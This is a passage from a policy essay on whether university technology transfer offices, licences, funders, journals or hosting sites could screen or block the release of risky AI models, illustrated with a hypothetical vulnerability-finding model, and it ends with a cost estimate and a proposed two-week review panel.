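The second result is roughly 1 in 80,000. Even if several of those guesses are far too low, the licence gives the university almost no legal power over the foreign user.

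A university could change some of the numbers in the company's column. If Congress or the courts removed all doubt about the underlying right, the total would rise only to about 2.3%. If the university somehow detected 90% of violations, the total would rise to 4.1%, and if it were 80% likely to sue, the total would rise to 5.5%. Doing both would bring it to about 16%. So a university that wants its ban to have legal force should probably spend less on drafting and more on a way to receive complaints and a fund for acting on them.

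### What an unenforced ban still does

A company may obey a licence that nobody is likely to enforce. Its lawyers do not know how a court would rule on model weights, and they can usually avoid the risk by choosing another model. Customers and investors may also ask which licences its products depend on. Jewitt and colleagues' results do not necessarily contradict this, because the public projects they studied include hobby and student work, and most company code is private. Nobody appears to have measured how often a RAIL has changed what a company did. The ban is probably most useful in doubtful cases, such as when a sales team wants to offer the model to a client with a poor reputation.

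Some governments also treat these terms as useful. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation prefers open models with a licence that forbids unethical uses, according to McDuff and colleagues. California's AI Transparency Act goes further. When a large provider of generative AI licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If the provider learns that the licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This duty gives the licensor a reason to enforce the licence that an ordinary RAIL does not.

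The most practical way to enforce the ban may be through hosting sites, which can remove a model under their own rules without deciding whether copyright protects the weights. If someone reposted the flaw-finding model as a ready-made hacking tool, the laboratory could point to the broken licence and ask the site to take it down, though removal would hinder mostly casual users. The laboratory should be careful about filing a formal copyright notice, because anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in one can be liable for damages.

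The ban may also influence what other researchers consider acceptable, but a norm is hard to establish when leading developers seem unsure about use restrictions. Stable Diffusion's licence changed from one with use restrictions to an open-source one and back again. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

Henderson and Lemley argue, however, that broad terms discourage good-faith research. Security researchers have particular reason to worry, since their work can look like an attack. A careful researcher may avoid the flaw-finding model because of a doubtful clause that a criminal would ignore.

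Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them directly. San Francisco's city attorney took roughly this approach in August 2024, suing the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law. The city did not have to own the models, prove that the operators had accepted a licence, or persuade the models' developers to sue.

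## Can the technology transfer office act as a chokepoint?

A university can do little about misuse once its model is public, so it has to stop a dangerous release beforehand. The technology transfer office (TTO) is an obvious place to try. Researchers across campus already send it their inventions, sometimes before they publish. It can license what the university owns, and it answers to the university rather than to a sponsor or company. Its staff are used to reading unpublished work in confidence and asking for short delays to publication. Adding a question about misuse to the disclosure form would take almost no work.

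These offices also handle more software than their reputation for drugs and devices suggests. AUTM (2025), the professional association for technology transfer staff, reported in a webinar that US institutions grant about 6,000 nonexclusive licences and 2,000 exclusive ones a year. The numbers were much closer 20 years ago, and the chair of AUTM's metrics committee linked the change to software and computer science in particular. The University of Utah's *The U remains a pathfinder for tech commercialization* reports 141 copyright licences in 2025, for software, data and similar material.

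A chokepoint is a step that every release must pass through, where someone is able and willing to stop it. The technology transfer office could serve as one only if it learned of each release in time, had the authority to stop it, could judge the risk, and had a reason to act.

### How much reaches the office

Researchers have long bypassed their technology transfer offices. *The Disclosure and Licensing of University Inventions* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 2003) surveyed the offices of 62 US universities. Directors said that persuading faculty to disclose inventions was one of their main problems, and many thought they heard about well under half of the commercially promising inventions on campus. According to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows regional innovation policy, many directors also believed the best prospects never left the laboratory. One likely reason is that 71% of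 university inventions needed further applied work, which the scientist may not have wanted to do. Filling in the forms also takes time. However, the directors were estimating the number of inventions they had not seen, so their figure is little more than an informed guess.

Patents give firmer numbers. *US Faculty Patenting* (Thursby, Fuller and Thursby, 2009) examined the ownership of 5,811 patents that named American faculty as inventors. Companies were the sole owners of 26%, although university policies would normally give the university ownership. Much of this may have been legitimate. The company-owned patents were less basic than the university-owned ones, which suggests that they came from consulting. Many universities let faculty consult on terms that let the client own the invention. Faculty in engineering and the physical sciences were more likely than biologists to assign patents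 to established companies.

In *The Bayh-Dole Act and Scientist Entrepreneurship*, Aldridge and Audretsch (2011) surveyed about 140 researchers who held patents and some of the largest grants from the National Cancer Institute, and found that roughly one in four had started a company. In a related 2010 paper, they reported that about 30% of such scientists had commercialised research without assigning their patents to the university.

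These studies apply only partly to AI. They cover inventions that someone hoped to sell, one sampled only cancer researchers, and all three are more than a decade old. A laboratory that plans to give its model away has even less reason to file a disclosure, since it needs neither a patent nor a licensee. The share of AI releases that bypass the office is therefore probably higher than 26% or 30%, though no one appears to have measured it. Patents leave a public record that outsiders can compare with university files, but nobody keeps a similar register of uploaded models.

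Federal agencies also have trouble detecting unreported inventions. Officials and others told GAO that some researchers probably fail to report inventions made with federal money, in some cases because they do not realise they have made one. The government's online reporting system, iEdison, cannot record that an award produced no inventions, so an agency cannot easily tell whether there were none or the researchers failed to report them. Even if every researcher obeyed the reporting rules, the technology transfer office would miss many models, because weights are seldom patentable.

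### An afternoon against two years

Federal rules allow two months to report an invention and two years to elect title, and universities use that time. Of the 11,450 inventions that funding recipients disclosed in fiscal year 2024, GAO found that 37.8% were still awaiting a decision on title at least ten months after the year ended. That pace is reasonable for a new material that needs a manufacturer, but it is much too slow to control the release of a model that a student can upload the same day.

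The flaw-finding laboratory's disclosure is dated Sunday, 1 March 2026. If the students post the paper and weights on Monday afternoon, the office will have had the form for less than one working day. Nobody will have broken a rule, because the federal deadlines do not require the laboratory to wait.

The office may also have less reason in future to ask for a delay in publication while it files a patent application. Foreign rights are the main reason to file before publishing, and Ritti (2026) reports in *US university, research institution licensing stays strong amid patent retreat* that foreign patent applications by US universities and research institutions fell by 40% in 2025.

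A university could fix the timing with a rule, such as requiring two weeks' notice before anyone uploads the weights of a model in a listed category. This would be a new duty for researchers, so the university would have to persuade them to comply rather than just rely on the existing disclosure form.

### What the office can refuse

If the university owns the code, the technology transfer office can refuse to license it, but this gives the office only limited control over release. The power does not extend to the paper, because a university generally cannot waive its researchers' right to publish, as Contreras explains. Some universities also let developers choose an open-source licence without asking. Researchers can also technically upload their work without a licence. A professor who posted weights against the office's wishes might face discipline, but other people would already have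 the file.

A technology transfer office usually turns down an unpromising invention by declining title to it, which can make release easier. The inventor can then often keep the rights if the funding agency agrees, and the National Research Council's *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011) describes this as accepted practice. In GAO's data, one reason recipients wrote in for declining title was that they planned to release the software as open source. An office that wanted to restrain a dangerous tool would instead have to keep title and refuse to license it.

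A technology transfer office's (TTO's) authority to block a release would have to come from university leadership. The National Research Council recommends that these offices report to the university's research leadership, such as the provost or vice provost for research. A provost could forbid the release of certain weights without the TTO's approval, but could just as easily give that role to someone else.

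### What the staff look for

The best evidence on what these offices consider comes from GAO's April 2026 analysis of 50,260 inventions disclosed to 30 agencies between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Recipients elected title to about 56% and declined 21%. They were still considering 18%, and the rest were unpatented research tools or biological materials. Anyone who declines title has to choose a reason from a list in iEdison:

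| Reason for declining title | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Low commercial potential | 72.2% |
| Not patentable | 10.3% |
| Did not give the expected results | 2.0% |
| Budget limits | 0.8% |
| Immature market | 0.3% |
| Other | 14.2% |

The list has no entry for misuse, so someone worried about it would have to choose "other" and type in an explanation. About 1,470 of the 10,325 refusals fall under "other", and GAO gives only a couple of examples of these explanations.

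The table is good evidence that these offices are asked about money and patents, but weak evidence that no one in them ever thinks about harm. The figures cover companies as well as universities, although the refusal rates for nonprofits (23%), which include private universities, and for state organisations (20%) were close to the average. An office that feared misuse might also keep title to control the licensing, and so would never give a reason for refusing it.

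Most technology transfer offices would struggle anyway to judge whether the flaw-finding model could write a working attack. That takes a security specialist, a test environment and some attempts to fine-tune the model. The offices' staff usually have backgrounds in business, law or technology, and they assess markets and patents. The National Research Council found that expertise varies greatly between offices even for ordinary licensing. Turnover makes this worse. In AUTM's latest salary survey, almost 60% of the profession had been in their current role for three years or less.

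### Workload and incentives

AUTM's licensing survey for fiscal year 2024 covered more than 200 US institutions, which received over 25,000 disclosures, an average of roughly 125 each. Disclosures rose that year while licensing staff fell by about 4%. According to AUTM, each staff member completed slightly under eight licences or options.

The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impact of the Bayh-Dole Act and Academic Technology Transfer* (2026) reports 10,277 licences and options in 2025. If each person still handled about eight a year, some 1,300 people did that work, and each also had about 20 new disclosures to deal with, on top of existing patents and licences. This estimate is rough, because it combines data from two years and a few people issue hundreds of simple copyright licences. Still, someone with that workload has little time to investigate a free release that won't lead to a deal.

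Universities also give technology transfer offices several jobs. The National Research Council lists four common ones: spreading knowledge, helping the regional economy, serving faculty and raising revenue. It advises universities not to aim for large profits and says the first goal should be "expeditious and wide dissemination" of technology for the public good. Even an office that followed this advice would therefore aim to release technology quickly.

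Technology transfer offices also face outside pressure to commercialise research. Universities compare themselves on disclosures, patents, licences, start-ups and income, and no standard measure counts the harms an office prevents. Agarwal's *From Lab to Marketplace* describes a new five-year national initiative, led by the National Academy of Inventors and the US Patent and Trademark Office, to turn research into products faster. The Bayh-Dole Coalition recounts, with some irritation, that the White House's July 2026 science report went further and criticised the "Failure of the Passive Model", in which the government funds universities, protects their intellectual property and waits for innovations to arrive.

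The technology transfer office is more likely to be indifferent to a release than to have a conflict of interest. The university earns nothing from a model that its researchers give away, so the office has no financial reason to either delay or speed up the release. A conflict arises when a company offers to pay well for an exclusive licence to a risky tool. Gross licensing income fell by about 24% in fiscal year 2024, mostly because payments linked to COVID-19 products declined, and a director with a shrinking budget might be reluctant to scrutinise the buyer closely.

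### Offices that already consider more than money

Technology transfer offices can change their habits. The best-known attempt to change them began in 2006, when Stanford's dean of research called a small meeting of research officers and licensing directors. In March 2007, eleven universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges published *In the Public Interest*, usually called the Nine Points. Its recommendations include that universities keep the right to use their own inventions in research, write exclusive licences so that companies develop the technology, keep research tools widely available, and consider patients and regions that commercial markets neglect. More than 70 other organisations had endorsed it by 2011, and Contreras now puts adoption at over a hundred institutions.

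The Nine Points are not binding, but Contreras credits them with influencing licensing norms. Their effect is easiest to see in contract terms. Universities now commonly reserve research rights for other nonprofits as well as themselves, and set milestones that an exclusive licensee must meet. It is harder to say how much of this the document caused, since some of the change came earlier, through pressure from students and faculty. In 2001, a campaign by students and faculty at Yale, helped by the press, pushed the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb to supply an HIV drug based on Yale's patents to African patients at nominal cost.

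Nearly all of these reforms widen access to technology. Only the seventh point, on export regulations, has much to do with security, and its explanatory text is mainly about the risk that a university could lose its fundamental research exclusion by carelessly licensing confidential information. None of the nine points covers whether an invention is too dangerous to release. Adding a tenth point on this would be an easy first step, but a nonbinding sentence would not give an office the staff or authority it lacks.

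The closest precedent for misuse screening by a licensing office is probably the Broad Institute's 2016 agreement to license its CRISPR gene-editing patents to Monsanto for use in crops. The institute, which is affiliated with MIT and Harvard, barred Monsanto from making gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, and sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year. It also barred work on tobacco for human use. These restrictions worked because Monsanto needed permission to use a strong patent and had a great deal to lose by breaking the terms. Someone who downloads a file of model weights needs no such permission and has much less to lose.

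The nearest example in software is at the University of Washington, where requests from five countries for certain protein-design tools get extra review. Staff check who is requesting a tool, having already decided that the tool can be released. No US technology transfer office appears to publish a procedure for testing AI models for misuse before release.

### Other places to stop a release

The TTO looks weak on all five conditions, but the alternatives have gaps too. The ratings below are judgements based on how each body normally works.

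| Control point | Sees the release? | In time? | Can stop it? | Can judge the risk? | Has reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer office | Some | Sometimes | Licences only | Rarely | Weak |
| Funding agency at award | Proposals, not finished models | Too early to know what the model can do | Yes, through award terms | Often | Varies by agency |
| Export control office | Mainly restricted work and foreign transfers | If the laboratory asks | Only where export law applies | Knows the law better than the risk | Strong, because of penalties |
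| Dual-use review body | Pathogen experiments, few models | Yes, for experiments | Yes, for work the policy covers | In biology; seldom for AI | Strong |
| Journal | Papers, seldom weights | Often after a preprint | Only its own publication | Usually the method, not the model | Moderate |
| Hosting platform | Everything on its site | Only if it checks before upload | Only its own copies | The largest may | Mixed |

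Funding agencies have the clearest authority, and they can use it before a laboratory becomes attached to a finished model. They cannot know at that stage what the model will do, but they can require a test later, as the Energy Department does in the longer of its Genesis agreements. This seems the most promising use of the award, since the agency does not have to predict anything and the laboratory knows the rule from the start. The requirement would still not cover work that private donors fund.

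Export control officers have the strongest reason to be careful, because mistakes can lead to fines or prison, but they have little say over a fully open release.

A dual-use review body comes closest to meeting all five conditions, though only for pathogens. Universities could give a similar body responsibility for AI. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes something related that Stanford has tried at the funding stage. Researchers seeking grants from the university's AI institute had to discuss the risks of their projects with a faculty panel before they received the money. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. They wanted grants from the institute, so they had good reason to answer favourably.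 The panel also reviewed plans for projects rather than the models themselves. But the programme is decent evidence that computer scientists will accept review by their colleagues if it comes early and doesn't take long.

Journals have occasionally held back dangerous work. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The journals held the papers for several months while officials and scientists argued. The board then accepted revised versions, and both papers were published in full by June 2012. AI researchers usually post a preprint before or soon after they submit a paper, so an editor with the same worry about a model would normally be too late to keep the details from coming out.

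Unlike almost everyone else on the list, hosting platforms have access to the model weights. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTube presenter had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but people had already copied it. Running automated tests before publishing each new model would work better, but the platform would have to test an enormous number of harmless models, and a determined developer could use another site.

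### What screening 600 disclosures a year would take

Suppose a large university decides to use its TTO as a chokepoint anyway, and the office receives 600 invention disclosures a year. That would make it one of the busiest in the country. MIT's *FY2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 684, the most of any university in AUTM's survey for that year, and the University of Florida's *UF turns research strength into innovation impact* (2026) lists 461.

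The university screens invention disclosures in three stages. A staff member first reads every disclosure for signs that the invention could help someone cause serious harm. A trained reviewer then looks at the disclosures that raise a concern and talks to the researchers. Finally, a specialist tests the few models that still look risky, both before and after fine-tuning. The quantities here are assumptions, since no office has published real ones.

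| Stage | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 600 disclosures at 15 minutes each | 150 |
| Closer review | 10% of them (60) at 4 hours each | 240 |
| Full testing | 10 models at 80 hours each | 800 |
| Total | | 1,190 |

This is roughly three-quarters of a full-time job, assuming one person has about 1,600 productive hours a year. At $180,000 a year for salary and benefits, and $5,000 in computing for each full test, the work would cost about $185,000 a year. That salary may be too low for someone who could work at an AI company.

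A large university could afford this cost, which is about 0.3% of the $60.9 million that MIT's licensing office reported in licensing and equity revenue in fiscal year 2025. One university told GAO that it had hired another full-time employee to meet a new duty, after a 2023 change to iEdison required annual reports on every invention to which it held title.

The total depends mostly on how many models need full testing. If 30 needed it instead of 10, the work would take 2,790 hours, or about one and three-quarter jobs. The estimate also leaves out models and tools that researchers never disclose. If the university's laboratories posted another 400 of these a year, and they needed attention at the same rates, the office would need about 820 more hours. The true figure would probably be higher, because all 400 would be software or AI, while many of the 600 disclosures would be for things like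 catheters and crop varieties.

Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. AI researchers tend to finish work just before the deadlines for major conferences. If four of the ten risky models arrived in the same month, one specialist testing full time would need eight weeks to test them all. The university would have to pay for outside help, make some laboratories wait two months, or release the last models untested.

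Smaller universities would have too little screening work to justify hiring a specialist. An office with 125 disclosures a year would need only about 250 hours of screening, including two full tests. A licensing officer who tested two models a year would get too little practice to become good at it. Several universities could share one testing team. The National Research Council already lists evaluating disclosures among the tasks that offices can share or contract out.

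None of this spending would help with models that the office sees too late. Suppose researchers disclose half of their risky models, and a quarter of those disclosures arrive before the upload. The office would have a chance to stop one risky model in eight, however good its specialist was. The university would gain more from a rule requiring advance notice than from a second tester.

### The academic freedom objection

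Many professors would object to letting a technology transfer office block a release. The American Association of University Professors' 1940 statement on academic freedom, which most American universities accept in some form, entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", and an administrator's veto is hard to reconcile with that. An administrator might call work unsafe to block it when the real objection is that it is embarrassing or politically awkward. At a state university, which is part of the government, a researcher could also argue that a compulsory veto violates the First Amendment.

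Outside pressure makes the objection stronger. The Commerce Department has already threatened Harvard's patents during a wider political dispute. If one university office could stop any AI release, an official who wanted to block a particular model would have a single office to pressure, which might be easier than pressuring dozens of separate laboratories.

Universities already limit research for good reasons. One committee must approve experiments on human subjects, and another reviews work with dangerous pathogens. Supporters of screening can cite these reviews as a precedent, but only a partial one, because the committees mostly control how researchers do their work, not whether they may publish it.

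A better reply is that universities already accept delays for commercial reasons. The National Research Council found that they generally agree to reasonably short delays when corporate sponsors and licensees ask for them, and Contreras's sample licence allows up to 90 days in total. A university that will hold a paper for three months to protect a company's patent cannot easily argue that holding model weights for two weeks to test them for misuse is an intolerable burden. The safety delay would also be narrower, because it would apply only to the weights and the paper could be published immediately.

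This reply justifies a short delay but not a permanent veto by the TTO. Its staff should not decide what a professor may release, and most would probably not want to. A faculty panel that includes security and biology specialists would have more credibility, and researchers should be able to appeal to the provost. The National Research Council suggested a similar body for ordinary licensing, a standing advisory committee that does not review routine disclosures but can consider exceptional cases.

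The panel should only advise, and the release date should be fixed in advance, so that the review does not put the laboratory's exemption from export controls at risk. But a stubborn investigator can then ignore good advice.

Under such a rule, the flaw-finding laboratory would tell the TTO on 1 March that it planned to release its weights on 16 March, and would post its paper on 2 March as before. The TTO would recognise the category and pass the model to the panel the same day. The panel's specialist would have two weeks to test whether the model can write working attacks, and would give the investigator the results in writing. If the model could write them, the investigator could choose hosted access instead. If the investigator uploaded the weights anyway, the university would at least have a record of the warning.
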